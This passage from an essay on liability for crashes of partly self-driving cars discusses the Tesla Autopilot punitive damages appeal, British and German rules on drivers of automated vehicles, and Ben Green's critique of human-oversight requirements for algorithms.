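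The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that it makes no sense to punish Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The two findings can be consistent, because punitive damages punish a company's conduct rather than divide the blame for a crash, and that conduct can be bad even when the driver's is worse. Whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough under Florida law is for the appeals court to decide.

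A single verdict also does not establish a trend. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025). The Florida victims were bystanders who had not agreed to anything and could not have supervised the car.

### Immunity in Britain, alertness in Germany

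American courts mostly divide the blame after a crash. Britain and Germany have tried to settle in advance when a driver answers for a car that drives itself.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge" for someone in a position to drive while an authorised system does the driving. Prosecutors can't charge this person over how the car drives, such as for speeding or running a red light. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

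A takeover request starts a transition period, and the immunity lasts until the person takes control or the period runs out. The period has to be long enough for the person to get ready, and the car has to cope if nobody responds. A driver who crashed two seconds into a longer period would therefore keep her immunity. A driver who ignored the request, or was merely too slow, would lose it when the period ended, although prosecutors would still have to prove an offence. The government planned to bring the scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested the point at which immunity ends.

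Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers of Level 3 cars turn their attention away from the road. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car requests it, or when they should recognize from obvious circumstances that the system can no longer be used as intended, even without a request. This second duty requires more of a driver watching a film than the British rules do. The car must make its request with enough time in reserve, but the Act doesn't specify a number of seconds.

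"Without delay" in German law means without blameworthy delay, so a driver who responds at once to a two-second warning and still crashes has probably met the duty. But in a compensation claim, German law presumes the driver was at fault unless the driver shows otherwise. The car must store the time and place of each change of control and each takeover request, and these records help settle the question. Victims don't have to wait for an answer, because the registered keeper is liable up to a limit regardless of fault. In Britain, the insurer first pays the victim of a self-driving car crash and can then claim against the manufacturer.

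### The case for holding the driver responsible

Shifting blame away from drivers gives them less reason to put their phones away, and most crashes in which a driver was not watching begin with the driver's choice. American investigators estimated how long the hazard was visible in some Autopilot crashes, and in more than half of those an attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds. Calling all of those drivers crumple zones would be wrong. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a trade association of manufacturers told the appeals court in the Tesla case that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving.

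That argument is strong against excusing drivers but weaker against holding makers liable as well. The threat of punishment can deter someone from starting a video, but it can't shorten a takeover time and probably can't keep a person vigilant for hours. The maker decides how late a warning comes and how easily a driver can evade a lockout. In the same appeal, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers similarly argued that liability encourages safer products. The lawyers have an interest in that conclusion, as the manufacturers have in theirs. Too much liability can also discourage useful systems, and it was one reason carmakers gave up Level 3.

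### Does a human overseer make a bad system acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes flawed systems look safe enough to use and lets agencies and suppliers pass responsibility to front-line staff. Green wants an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. He says the public should then be able to review the agency's justification.

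Level 2 cars are a close parallel. A car that might not brake for a stationary vehicle at motorway speed would be unacceptable if it drove unsupervised, but companies can sell it because a person is supposed to be watching.

Supporters of human oversight can reply that drivers are better placed to oversee automation than the officials Green discusses. A caseworker who reviews a risk score may never learn whether it was right, but a driver can see the obstacle and usually knows what to do. The Tesla drivers recorded by MIT researchers handled thousands of tricky situations without responding late. Human oversight can therefore work on the road, at least for some drivers and for a while.

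Another reply is that removing the overseer, or the system, may not make anyone safer. Drivers without automation also look at their phones, and drivers without Autopilot have run the stop sign at the Key Largo junction. But this doesn't answer Green's demand for evidence before a system goes on sale. A carmaker could meet that demand by showing that ordinary owners still intervene in time after months of use. Simulator and field studies have not yet shown this for the rare emergencies in which people die.
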